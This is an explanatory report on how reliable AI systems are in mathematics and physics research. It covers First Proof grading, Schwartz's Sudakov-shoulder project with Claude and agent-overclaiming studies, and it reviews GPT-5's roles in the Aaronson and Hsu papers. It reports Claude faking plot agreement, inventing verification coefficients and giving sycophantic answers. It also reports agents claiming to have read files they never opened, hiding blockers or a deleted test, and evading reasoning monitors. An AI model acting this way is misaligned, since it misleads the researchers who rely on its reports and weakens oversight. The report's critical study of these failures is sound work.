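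So a separate review found faults that self-review had missed, even though the same model did both. But the 206 results were not a random sample, and no mathematician determined which of the 20 rejections were justified.

The full version of Ansatz recorded solutions to nine of the ten October problems, the same nine that ProofCouncil solved. That agreement is encouraging, but GPT-6 Astra both wrote and checked the proofs, and no expert has graded them. Jiang and colleagues warn against ranking Ansatz alongside the systems that experts graded. On the June problems, Ansatz also recorded a full solution to problem 4, on which none of the four official systems had made substantial progress. An expert's reading would be most valuable for this solution, because ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had also presented a complete proof of problem 4 that relied on a theorem it had made up.

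### The price of reading a wrong proof

Thirty referees working for two days provide 60 days of expert time, or about 1.5 days for each of the 39 submissions in June and about 1.3 days for each of the 45 in October. These rough averages assume that every referee worked on both days. We can use them to estimate how much expert time it takes to get one correct proof if somebody has to read all of a system's submissions.

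| System | Computing cost per correct proof | Expert time per correct proof |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, June | $23 | 3.1 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, October | $5 | 1.9 days |
| ProofCouncil, October | $210 | 1.5 days |

For a system that answers directly, the expert time spent reading proofs costs far more than the computing. ProofCouncil uses about $205 more computing than GPT-6 Astra for each correct proof, but saves about 0.4 days of reading. If a day of an expert's time is worth more than about $480, ProofCouncil's proofs are cheaper overall. First Proof's organisers worry that the price of computing may become a barrier to basic research, and that concern still applies to mathematicians who have more time than money.

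Individual wrong proofs varied widely around the averages. Momus's attempt at problem 4 stated two false inequalities on the first page, which a referee could refute by rescaling the shapes, because the two sides grew at different rates. ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 8 took much longer to assess. The referees debated whether to reject it, thought the missing fact was probably true and spent a lot of time trying to prove it. On problem 10, one referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite ProofCouncil's proof, even though its approach was correct.

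A reader can save time by starting with the step the argument most depends on, especially if the proof calls it standard or attributes it to a paper. In at least seven of the 22 failed submissions in June, a crucial step relied on a citation that did not contain what the proof needed. Comparing the cited theorem with the claim can take minutes, whereas reading the rest of the proof may take days. This check will not find a mistake in a long calculation, so a proof that passes still needs a full reading.

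## Checks that were reported but not made

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, had Claude Opus 4.5 do a particle physics calculation. By the end of the third day, the model had written a 20-page draft with equations, references and plots that showed the theory agreeing with a computer simulation. Schwartz recounts in an essay published by Anthropic in March 2026 that when he read the draft closely, he found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make the plots match.

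The June referees of First Proof could expose an invented theorem by opening the paper it supposedly came from. But a claim such as "I verified this formula" cites no source, so a reader can check it only by inspecting the record of the work or repeating the verification.

### A problem that Schwartz could have solved alone

When an electron collides with a positron, its antiparticle, the energy can turn into quarks and gluons, which fly apart and produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. The C-parameter describes the overall shape of the debris on a scale from 0, if everything travels along a single line, to 1, if the debris spreads evenly in all directions.

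Schwartz (2026), in *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory*, the paper that came out of the project, gives this formula for three outgoing particles:

*C* = 6(1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂)(1 − *x*₃) / (*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃)

Each *x* is a particle's share of the energy, scaled so that the three add up to 2. If the particles have equal energy, each *x* is 2/3 and *C* is 3/4. An unequal split, such as 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, gives a *C* of 0.64. *C* can never exceed 3/4 with three particles, so any higher value needs a fourth particle.

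Physicists predict how often each value of *C* occurs through a series of approximations. The simplest allows only three particles, and its prediction drops abruptly to zero at 3/4. The next allows a fourth particle, but it contains a term that grows like the square of ln(*C* − 3/4). That square is about 21 when *C* is 0.01 above 3/4 and about 85 when *C* is 0.0001 above it, and it grows without limit as *C* gets closer to 3/4, which doesn't happen in real collisions. Resummation fixes this by adding up the largest terms from all the approximations at once, which produces a smooth curve. Physicists call the problem region around 3/4 a Sudakov shoulder.

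Nobody had published a full treatment of this shoulder, but Schwartz was confident he could do the calculation himself. He gives projects like this to second-year graduate students. It had established methods and a clear end point, so he could check every step. He reasoned that a model that failed here would certainly fail at research that requires more judgement.

He first asked the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and all of them failed. He then guided Claude through the work with text prompts alone. He did not edit its files or paste in his own calculations, though he allowed himself to paste in work by GPT and Gemini. With help from those two models, Claude drew up a plan of 102 tasks in seven stages. It made its first false report of progress when it said it was ready for the second stage after finishing 7 of the 14 tasks in the first.

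### The failures and what exposed them

| What Claude presented | What it had done | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Plots in which theory and simulation agree | Adjusted parameters until they matched | Schwartz questioned individual terms, including one with ln 3 |
| A standard uncertainty band | Left out one kind of variation and smoothed the curve | The plot looked too good |
| Documents verifying the formulas | Invented coefficients that were not in the paper | Schwartz challenged the documents |
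| A rule for the effect of low-energy radiation | Asserted it without a derivation | Schwartz asked for a new derivation from scratch |
| Code for the resummed prediction | Simplified the formula to match other examples | Hours of debugging |
| The paper's central formula | Copied it from a different physical system | Hours of checking by Schwartz |

Agreement between theory and simulation is evidence only if the two could have disagreed. Suppose a formula predicts 10 events where the simulation gives 12. Multiplying the formula by 1.2 makes them match on the plot, but the mistake that caused the gap is still in the formula and will affect its other predictions.

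The uncertainty band should have shown how far the terms left out of the calculation might shift the curve. To estimate this, physicists vary certain arbitrary settings in three parts of the calculation. Claude judged one set of variations too large and dropped it, which makes a band too narrow. Claude then altered the curve to make it look smoother. The correct plot in the published paper looks much like the false one, so a reader could not have told them apart by eye.

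Schwartz had asked for the verification documents to confirm that the resummed formula, expanded term by term, reproduced the ordinary approximations. According to one of them, the coefficients "are constructed to satisfy" a consistency condition, so they were certain to pass it. The simplified code had the same defect, because it gave the expected answer in a limiting case whether or not the physics was right. These documents were fabrications in the sense of the first section, since they described a check that Claude had not made.

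The draft stated twice that low-energy radiation raises *C* in proportion to its energy. When Claude derived the effect properly, it found that *C* grows with the square of the radiation's momentum out of the plane of the three jets. In the finished paper, this quadratic behaviour explains why the simplest prediction drops suddenly at 3/4.

The most serious error was in the factorization formula, which splits the prediction into separate pieces for the initial collision, the three jets and the low-energy radiation. Every later result depended on it. The copied version looked natural, and Schwartz himself missed the problem at first. Claude had not recognised that the part describing the jets needed a new derivation. Once Schwartz found the error, he only had to tell Claude that this part was wrong and had to be derived again, and Claude corrected the formula and recalculated the later results.

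### How well the remedies worked

Schwartz got the most reliable results from the field's standard cross-checks. One is to confirm that the dependence of each piece of the factorization formula on an arbitrary energy scale cancels when the pieces are combined, because a measurable prediction cannot depend on that scale. Another is to compare the new formula with known results. Any correct derivation has to reproduce the coefficient of the squared logarithm near the shoulder, which Stefano Catani and Bryan Webber had already worked out. It is 2*C*<sub>F</sub> + *C*<sub>A</sub>, with *C*<sub>F</sub> = 4/3 for each of the two quark jets and *C*<sub>A</sub> = 3 for the gluon jet, which makes 17/3.

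Each of these checks turned up errors in the equations or the code. Claude needed about five minutes for each, whereas a student who had to learn the method might need two weeks. But Claude did not know which checks to make, so Schwartz had to name them. He also had to look at the work itself, because Claude had invented the coefficients when asked for a check of this kind.

He also had the models check each other's work. Claude wrote out its calculations in more detail than the paper would contain, and GPT and Gemini went through them before he did. Claude and GPT caught each other's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral, which Claude then used. When all three models agreed, the result was usually right, but in a few cases all three had missed terms. None of them could correctly apply MS-bar, a common convention for removing the infinities that arise in such calculations. The convention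 also removes a constant, log(4π), that comes with the infinities, and the models could not work out what to do with a leftover log(4π).

Shared gaps like these limit how much additional reviewers can help. Suppose three models each miss 20% of errors. If they missed them independently, only 0.8% of errors would get past all three. If half of the errors each model misses are missed by every model, at least 10% will get through, and a fourth model with the same gap will not catch them.

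Claude tended to stop looking once it had found one error, so Schwartz kept asking it to check again until it found nothing new. This uncovered more mistakes, but at one stage Claude could find no further errors in a draft whose central formula was still wrong. If Schwartz pushed for long enough, Claude would also give the answer he seemed to want, even without justification. Because of this sycophancy, corrections made under pressure need checking too.

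Finally, Schwartz added a rule to Claude's standing instructions file. It banned using phrases such as "this becomes" and "for consistency" to skip steps, and told Claude to "either show the calculation or say 'I don't know.'" Schwartz counts this among the tricks that worked, but writes that such instructions did too little to make verification honest. He did not repeat the project without the rule, so we don't know how much it helped. It at least makes skipped steps easier to find, because a reader can search a draft for the banned phrases.

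### What the two weeks produced

After 110 drafts, Schwartz had a paper with a new factorization theorem and predictions that experiments can test. Other physicists are using it, and a follow-up project is comparing it with experimental data. He estimates that the work would have taken him three to five months without AI, or one to two years with a second-year student. These are guesses about work that never took place, but the time saved would be large even if the true figures were half his estimates.

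The paper's abstract credits Claude with all the calculations, the numerical analysis and the preparation of the manuscript. Schwartz is the only author and takes full responsibility for the paper. His expertise also made the saving possible. A user without it would have had a professional-looking draft on the third day whose central formula was wrong, and might well have stopped there.

### Evidence that agents collected and ignored

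A single project gives little idea of how common such failures are. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for similar failures in agents, which are models that can take steps by themselves, such as running code or instruments. The team, led by N. M. Anoop Krishnan and Kevin Jablonka, ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. Some tasks followed a set procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. In others, the agent had to identify an unknown, such as the metal ions in a solution or the molecule that had produced a set of spectra.

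The agents ran on GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) or GPT-OSS-120B, an open model. Each model ran in two simple harnesses that passed its requests to the tools and returned the results.

According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, annotate 619 of the tasks step by step. It marked steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and linked related steps, such as a result and the hypothesis it contradicted. It had to support every label with a quotation from the record. On a sample of 25 runs, its labels agreed with human annotators' labels 95.7% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 92.6% of the time.

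| What happened in the run | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| It ignored evidence it had gathered | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis without designing a test | 53% |
| It revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| It supported a hypothesis with several independent tests | 7% |

One agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, then guessed without consulting the list. Another proposed a molecule in which six hydrogen atoms should have produced a certain signal, but the measured signal came from three. The agent noted the discrepancy and submitted the molecule anyway.

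The 53% refers to hypotheses that the agent did not set out to test. Science News describes these as claims without supporting evidence, but some may have had support. The 26% is a share of all the annotated runs, including any in which no contrary evidence turned up, so it understates how often agents changed course when they had reason to.

Ignored evidence also did more harm in some tasks than in others. Agents ignored evidence most often in tasks with a set procedure (82% of runs), where they generally did well. In tasks that required finding something hidden, they ignored evidence in 60% of runs, but an overlooked result there could determine the answer. Even the best combination of model and harness scored below 60% on the hardest versions of the ion and molecule problems.

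Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the failures to the models. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of harness for 1.5%. They also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps improved results in procedural tasks, but on the harder problems agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. They conclude that better harnesses cannot repair the reasoning. That goes further than the experiment supports, because neither harness had a separate checker like the one in Ansatz, which rejected work that the model's own review had passed.

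A more general objection, raised by Science News, is that the study did not cover agents built on the stronger reasoning models. All three of its models are well behind those of late 2026, which may revise their ideas more readily. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubts that written reasoning would settle the question, since a model can write correct steps and a wrong answer, or the reverse. It is therefore safer to check newer agents' reports against their actions.

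### Unread files and unreported obstacles

In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked each of 12 leading agents to review a collection of code or documents, then compared its final report with the record of the files it had opened. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four out of five of these, it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Slightly more than half of all runs therefore ended in a misleading report.

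*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the paper behind the test, describes a security audit by Claude Fable 5. The agent reported that it had read the full source code, about 100 files, but it had opened 41 of them and read 42% of the lines. The researchers had planted four defects in the code, and the agent reported none of them. Three were in files it had not opened, and the fourth was in one it had opened.

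When the agent reported checks it had not made, it missed planted defects almost twice as often as when it opened every file. Sharing the work among several agents increased the number of files they opened but did not make the reports more accurate.

Serious cases seem to be much rarer in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. The rates are hard to compare because the 2% figure excludes milder cases, and few everyday requests require an agent to read a hundred files.

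OpenAI reported a related problem when it released two models on 17 November 2026. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in two tests both models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The announcement also reports that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the failure to mention obstacles under the heading "Blocker Deception".

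*What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) repeats a headline from the technology site The New Stack that Astra is twice as likely to hide coding failures. The headline gives no baseline, so the doubling could be from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 60%.

An unreported obstacle can easily go unnoticed in scientific work. Suppose an agent has to average the readings from ten instruments, but one file is missing. If it averages the other nine and doesn't mention the gap, the result looks just as complete as an average of all ten.

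OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. A written rule can therefore work better than it did for Schwartz, at least with these models and this failure.

### Faking or carelessness

Schwartz writes that Claude "faked results, hoping I wouldn't notice", but he also calls it sloppy and says that it was fooling itself about the central formula.

Carelessness fits the copied formula and Claude's habit of going back to textbook conventions after Schwartz had told it to use others. It is a much weaker explanation for the plots. Careless mistakes should spoil a plot at least as often as they improve it, but the adjustments Schwartz describes all brought the plots closer to what he hoped to see.

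In one session in Zhang's study, a user asked an agent to update a set of tests. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user that the tests had been converted, with a tick beside the item. The omission is even harder to attribute to carelessness, because the agent had just written about the removal and is unlikely to have lost track of it.

Claude's own admissions are weaker evidence, because a model that tends to agree with its user may also agree with an accusation. After hours of debugging with Schwartz, Claude wrote "I cheated!" about the simplified code, in a reply that began by telling him he was absolutely right.

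None of this shows that a model intends to deceive anyone, and training may be enough to explain it. If developers reward reports of success and seldom check them, a model can learn to produce such reports, much as it learns to guess on tests that give no credit for a blank answer. "Faking" is still the better word for the altered uncertainty band, the invented coefficients and the deleted test, as long as it refers to the results and not to a motive.

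The distinction affects which remedy to use. Asking for a second look can correct a careless mistake, but a model that reports checks it has not made can also falsely report the second look. The user then needs evidence from outside the report, such as a log of the files the agent opened or a fresh run of the tests. A model's written reasoning is less dependable evidence. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

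## Two ideas from GPT-5, one sound and one mistaken

In September 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson released his first paper in which a key step of the main proof came from an AI. That December, the physicist Stephen Hsu announced a paper whose main idea also came from an AI. Both used GPT-5. The step in Aaronson's proof was correct, but other physicists soon showed that Hsu had drawn the wrong conclusion.

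Nobody has reported an invented source or a faked check in either case, and both men went over the model's equations themselves. But Aaronson already knew what the missing step had to achieve, while Hsu took from the model both a question and the test for answering it.

### A missing step in a quantum proof

Aaronson and Freek Witteveen were studying QMA, a class of yes-or-no problems. In each problem, an imaginary prover called Merlin sends a quantum state as evidence that the answer is yes, and a verifier called Arthur tests it on a quantum computer. If the answer is yes, some state makes Arthur accept with probability at least 2/3. If the answer is no, every state makes him accept with probability at most 1/3.

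Nobody knew whether the 2/3 could always be raised to exactly 1. In June 2025, Witteveen and Stacey Jeffery showed how to bring it within a "doubly exponentially" small distance of 1. For an input of size 10, an exponentially small distance might be 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. A doubly exponentially small one might be 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, which has more than 300 zeros after the decimal point. Aaronson asked whether anyone could get closer still while treating Arthur's test as a black box. About a week later, he and Witteveen proved that this was impossible.

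In the proof, Arthur's test depends on an angle θ, and a matrix, or square table of numbers, describes the test at each angle. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, a number calculated from its entries, is the best chance of acceptance that Merlin can achieve. Aaronson and Witteveen had to show that this eigenvalue could not be low at one angle and almost exactly 1 across a wide range of others. Each entry is a combination of a limited number of sine and cosine waves, and known theorems restrict how abruptly such a combination can change. The largest eigenvalue is generally not such a combination, so the theorems did not apply to it directly.

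Aaronson (2025) recounts in *The QMA Singularity* that he gave the problem to GPT-5-Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. After five minutes it produced an answer that was confident, plausible and wrong. Aaronson told it how he knew, and after a few more rounds, within half an hour, it suggested the function

*f*(θ) = 1/(1 − λ₁) + 1/(1 − λ₂) + … + 1/(1 − λ<sub>N</sub>)

where the λs are the eigenvalues at angle θ. An eigenvalue of 1/3 adds 1.5 to the sum, one of 0.9 adds 10, and one of 0.999999 adds a million. A single eigenvalue very close to 1 therefore makes the whole sum enormous. The sum is also a ratio of two wave combinations, and a theorem from 1969 limits how fast such a ratio can grow.

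### Why Aaronson could test each attempt in minutes

A suitable function had to show how close the largest eigenvalue was to 1, and it had to be simple enough for a growth theorem to apply. Aaronson and Witteveen could easily check both properties without AI. Aaronson had also worked on this kind of proof since 2008, so he could recognise a wrong answer quickly. An idea is worth having if its likely value justifies the effort of checking it, so even a series of mostly wrong suggestions was worthwhile here.

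Aaronson thought he and Witteveen would have needed a week or two to solve the problem themselves. Several readers pointed out that the function was a standard tool in the study of random matrices, and he agreed that it "should have" been obvious. The proof did not depend on the function being new.

One reader, Phillip Harris, asked whether GPT-5 had made things too complicated, and suggested multiplying the terms (1 − λ) together instead of adding up their reciprocals. The product is a plain wave combination, with no division. Aaronson, Harris and Witteveen (2025), in *Limits to black-box amplification in QMA*, use it to get the result in a few lines:

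1. Suppose that Arthur's chance of accepting is within δ of 1 whenever the answer is yes. One factor is then at most δ and the others are at most 1, so the product is at most δ.
2. When the answer is no, every eigenvalue is at most 1/3 and every factor is at least 2/3. With *q* eigenvalues, the product is at least (2/3)<sup>*q*</sup>.
3. A growth theorem limits how much larger the product can be in the second case than in the first. This gives δ ≥ (2/3)<sup>*q*</sup> × e<sup>−16*utq*</sup>, where *t* is the number of times Arthur uses the black box and *u* is the fixed gap between the yes angles and the no angle.

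Each extra quantum bit in Merlin's message doubles *q*, so δ can be doubly exponentially small but no smaller. GPT-5's suggestion was correct and useful, but Harris found a better one, which also solved a problem that the first version had left open. He became a coauthor.

Sam Hopkins, another researcher, commented on Aaronson's post that similar conversations usually produced arguments with hidden mistakes that took a long time to find. Aaronson's half hour is a published success, and we can't infer from it how often such attempts work.

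### Hsu's test for nonlinear theories

In quantum mechanics, an operator called the Hamiltonian determines how the state of a system changes over time. The standard theory is linear, meaning that the sum of two solutions is also a solution, because the Hamiltonian does not depend on the state. In the 1980s, Steven Weinberg explored nonlinear versions in which the Hamiltonian does depend on the state. Within a few years, Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski showed that such theories would allow signals to travel faster than light.

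Hsu, who works at Michigan State University, was testing models on papers he had written about nonlinear theories a decade earlier. He says on his podcast that GPT-5 summarised one paper correctly and then offered a new calculation that would show why a nonlinear theory "cannot remain foliation independent". The model stated this conclusion before deriving anything.

A foliation is a way of cutting spacetime into slices, each representing one moment. Observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment, so the predictions of a theory consistent with relativity cannot depend on the choice of slices. In the 1940s, Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger expressed this requirement as a condition on two points, *x* and *y*, that are too far apart for light to pass between them. Moving the slice slightly forward at *x* and then at *y* must give the same state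 as doing so in the reverse order.

In a nonlinear theory, moving the slice at *y* changes the state, which might change the Hamiltonian at *x*. GPT-5 added terms for this effect. Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, gives a condition that is equivalent to

[*H*<sub>x</sub> + *N*<sub>x</sub>, *H*<sub>y</sub> + *N*<sub>y</sub>] + *iħ*(δ<sub>y</sub>*N*<sub>x</sub> − δ<sub>x</sub>*N*<sub>y</sub>) = 0

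Here *H* is the ordinary energy density, *N* is the nonlinear addition, and δ<sub>y</sub>*N*<sub>x</sub> is the change in *N* at *x* when the slice moves at *y*. The bracket [*A*, *B*] = *AB* − *BA* is the difference between applying two operators in one order and in the other.

Hsu applied this criterion to three nonlinear theories. Two failed, but Weinberg's passed, provided that operators at distant points commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. Physicists call this condition microcausality. Hsu then argued that nonlinear evolution would destroy microcausality, so Weinberg's theory would fail too. *Physics Letters B* published the paper, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicised it.

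### Three pairs of Hamiltonians

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, noticed that the theories that failed were nonlocal as well as nonlinear. A Hamiltonian is local if each contribution to it involves only quantities at a single point, and nonlocal if any contribution combines quantities at different points.

*Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (Oppenheim, 2025) separates the two properties by pairing each of Hsu's nonlinear theories with a linear one of the same form. In the table, *O* and *P* are measurable quantities, and ⟨*O*⟩ is the average result of measuring *O* in the current state. A Hamiltonian that contains ⟨*O*⟩ depends on the state, so it is nonlinear. The factor *G* connects *x* only to past points from which light could have reached it.

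| Contribution combines | Linear version | Nonlinear version | Result of the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities at one point | *O*(x) | ⟨*O*(x)⟩ *O*(x), Weinberg's theory | Both pass |
| Quantities at any two points | *O*(y) *P*(x) | ⟨*O*(y)⟩ *P*(x) | Both fail |
| A quantity at a point and others in its past | *G* *O*(y) *P*(x) | *G* ⟨*O*(y)⟩ *P*(x), the Kaplan–Rajendran theory | Both fail |

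The criterion sorts theories by locality and does not detect nonlinearity. In every row, the linear and nonlinear versions get the same result, and only the change from local to nonlocal makes a difference. The criterion also passes Weinberg's theory, which Gisin and Polchinski had ruled out.

### Two entangled particles

Gisin and Polchinski's argument depends on entanglement. Two particles are entangled if their joint state cannot be split into a separate state for each. Suppose that Alice and Bob, who are far apart, each hold one of a pair of particles whose spins always turn out opposite when measured along the same axis:

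(|↑↓⟩ − |↓↑⟩)/√2

The first arrow is Alice's spin and the second is Bob's. In a Weinberg-type theory, Bob's particle could have the Hamiltonian λ⟨*Z*⟩*Z*, where *Z* is +1 for spin up and −1 for spin down.

| What Alice does | Bob's average ⟨*Z*⟩ | Bob's Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|
| Does not measure | 0 | 0 |
| Measures and finds spin up | −1 | −λ*Z* |
| Measures and finds spin down | +1 | λ*Z* |

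Alice's measurement instantly switches on Bob's Hamiltonian, however far away he is. In a linear theory, his Hamiltonian would be the same whatever she did.

Bob would not notice anything yet, because this Hamiltonian leaves a spin that points up or down unchanged. But suppose Alice tilts her measuring axis by 45°. Bob's spin then points in one of two opposite directions along the tilted axis and starts to rotate about the vertical. The two possible spins rotate in opposite directions, so after a quarter turn both lean towards the same side. If Bob then measures along that sideways direction, he gets the same result about 85% of the time, compared with 50% if Alice had not measured. With enough pairs, Bob can tell almost at once whether she measured, so Alice can send him a message faster than light.

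The Tomonaga–Schwinger criterion does not cover this situation. It compares the results of moving a slice forward in two different orders, which applies to how the state evolves between measurements but not to the measurement itself. Oppenheim concludes that entanglement and measurement were missing.

### A dispute over what had failed

The physicist Lajos Diósi agrees that Hsu's conclusion is wrong but disagrees with Oppenheim about why. Oppenheim holds that Weinberg's theory violates Lorentz invariance, the symmetry of special relativity, and that the criterion should therefore have rejected it. In *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, Diósi (2026) argues that the choice of slices makes no difference in such a theory. Faster-than-light signals would still be possible, but they need entanglement and the sudden change of state in a measurement.

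If Diósi is right, GPT-5's equation gives the correct answer about slices, and Hsu was wrong to overrule it. Hsu argued that unitary evolution preserves microcausality, but that this evolution is not unitary because it depends on the state. But once the starting state is fixed, the Hamiltonian at each moment is an ordinary operator, and the evolution it produces is unitary. Diósi (2026) proves this in *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* for Hamiltonians that depend on the state through averages such as ⟨*O*⟩, and shows that microcausality survives when the dependence is local. *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) treats Hsu's analysis as rebutted and describes the criterion as a test of locality.

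The conclusion GPT-5 stated in its original offer was therefore false for local theories like Weinberg's, and its own equation could have shown this.

### What the verifying models checked

Hsu had expected mistakes and used a method he calls generate and verify. One model proposes or calculates something. Another, or a fresh copy of the same one, receives the output with instructions to act as a "world class theoretical physicist" and review each equation and step of reasoning. The output then goes back for correction, and the cycle repeats. Hsu treats agreement among the models as a moderately good sign and persistent disagreement as a bad one.

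According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, Hsu used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max throughout, and added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the final rounds. The method worked on some kinds of error.

| Problem | What the models did | How Hsu or others settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Which past events can affect both *x* and *y* in the Kaplan–Rajendran theory | GPT-5 got it right, Gemini and Qwen-Max got it wrong, and all three later agreed | Hsu checked the answer himself |
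| Whether theorems from axiomatic field theory would help | They never agreed | Hsu studied the field and dropped the idea |
| Whether the criterion tests for nonlinearity | GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all missed the problem | Oppenheim found it |

The models in the last row were newer than most of those Hsu had used. Oppenheim asked them to review the published paper, and none noticed the flaw until he pointed it out. GPT-5.1 then replied that the "challenge was exactly the right one". Models tend to be sycophantic, so its agreement is weak evidence that it understood the objection.

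Verification may have failed to help partly because of how Hsu worded the prompt. Hsu asked whether the equations and steps were right, but not whether the criterion measured what the paper said it did, so the criterion could pass the review. Cross-model checks had caught errors in Schwartz's calculations, but those checks also compared steps with other steps. Oppenheim's trial was small, covering one paper and three models that are now out of date. It would be difficult to repeat with today's models because they could find his rebuttal online.

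Experts can miss the same flaw. In the first version of his essay *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), Oppenheim wrote that the mathematics was probably fine and that the paper merely answered a question physicists had settled 35 years earlier. GPT-5.1 had also told him that the paper contributed nothing new. He found the more serious flaw on a closer reading and updated the essay.

### Hsu's reply

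Hsu describes the criterion as necessary but not sufficient. A theory that fails it cannot be fully compatible with relativity, but one that passes may have other problems. On this view, the criterion can be useful even though Weinberg's theory passes it and still faces Gisin and Polchinski's argument.

Hsu also points to a theory that David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran designed so that no influence would travel faster than light. As he understands it, they believe the theory escapes the older argument, but it fails his criterion. In a comment on Oppenheim's essay, Hsu suggests that the new conditions may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks. He adds that examining nonlinear theories with field theory is worthwhile because physicists are still proposing them and it is notoriously hard to prove that a whole class of theories is impossible.

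Hsu is more cautious about microcausality in the podcast than in the paper. In the podcast, he calls it "questionable" whether microcausality survives in a nonlinear theory and says that some questions remain open. He doubts it because of his earlier work with Chiu Man Ho, in which distant, unentangled systems became entangled instantly. Diósi replies that the nonlinearity in that work was already nonlocal, so the result does not apply to a local theory like Weinberg's.

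The reply is a good defence of the equation, but the paper's main claim still fails. According to the abstract, nonlinear modifications lead to violations of the criterion, but Weinberg's theory is a counterexample. The claim is an overclaim in the sense used in this report's first section, because the calculations support it for certain nonlocal theories and Hsu extended it to nonlinear theories in general.

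### Kajuri's intermediate view

The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri takes a position between the two. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, he writes that he would be impressed if one of his graduate students had proposed the criterion. Hsu had given GPT-5 a big hint by telling it to consider the entire quantum field, which made the Tomonaga–Schwinger approach a fairly natural choice. But working out what that approach implies for nonlinear theories seemed new to Kajuri.

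Kajuri accepts Oppenheim's point about locality and refines it. In some theories, the operator itself involves distant points. In others, such as Kaplan and Rajendran's, the operator acts at one point, but the number multiplying it depends on the state elsewhere. The criterion detects both kinds, through different terms in the equation. Kajuri thinks it could still be useful for ruling out theories of the second kind, because they are harder to spot.

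His more serious worry is that the equation Hsu started from may not be well defined. In 1999, Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed that the Tomonaga–Schwinger approach breaks down in more than two spacetime dimensions, even for the simplest field. GPT-5 did not mention this result, although more than 100 papers cite it.

Hsu answered that the 1999 result concerned evolution between widely separated slices, while his criterion needed only tiny changes. Kajuri put this to Varadarajan, who said the tiny changes were exactly what was ill-defined. Hsu then said he should look at the 1999 paper more carefully, and suggested a version of the criterion might hold in a theory that ignores extremely short distances. Kajuri found that plausible, but nobody had worked it out. Hsu had warned that the most damaging mistakes happen when a model brings in a technique from a field the user does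 not know well.

Kajuri's comparison with a beginning graduate student applies to the models of 2025. By February 2026, the Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger was working with GPT-5.2 Pro and a stronger internal model on a conjecture about gluons that he had been unable to resolve, as the Harvard Gazette (2026) reports.

### Peer review as a filter

The referee for *Physics Letters B* read Hsu's paper closely enough to ask for an extra test, on the Kaplan–Rajendran theory. The request led to a result which Kajuri considers potentially the paper's most important, but the flaw remained. In the acknowledgements, Hsu says he used AI models "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work". He explained GPT-5's larger role in a separate article, so a referee who had only the paper would not have known that a model had proposed its main idea.

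In *Theoretical Physics Slop*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit points out that the paper is not obvious nonsense, and that an expert in the field has to work to find its flaws. He expects many more such papers and too few experts to read them. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder replied that "nonsense" was too harsh, and that hundreds of papers by humans confuse nonlocality with nonlinearity or make similar mistakes. Her comparison is fair, but it is no reason to trust peer review, which let those papers through as well.

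Replacing referees with models would probably make this problem worse. Woit worries that authors could have a model revise a paper until an AI reviewer accepts it. The revision and the review would then rely on the same kind of check, and three leading models had already missed the error in Hsu's paper.

A referee could have caught the problem with a control, meaning a case where the answer is already known. Physicists had known since 1990 that Weinberg's theory allows faster-than-light signals, so it was the natural control for a test of whether nonlinear theories conflict with relativity. Hsu had applied the test to Weinberg's theory, and the theory had passed. He took this as a reason to look for a further argument against the theory, but it was also a reason to ask what the criterion was measuring. Checking was simpler for Aaronson, because he already knew what his function had to do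 and could reject any that didn't do it.

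## Hypotheses and research ideas put to the test

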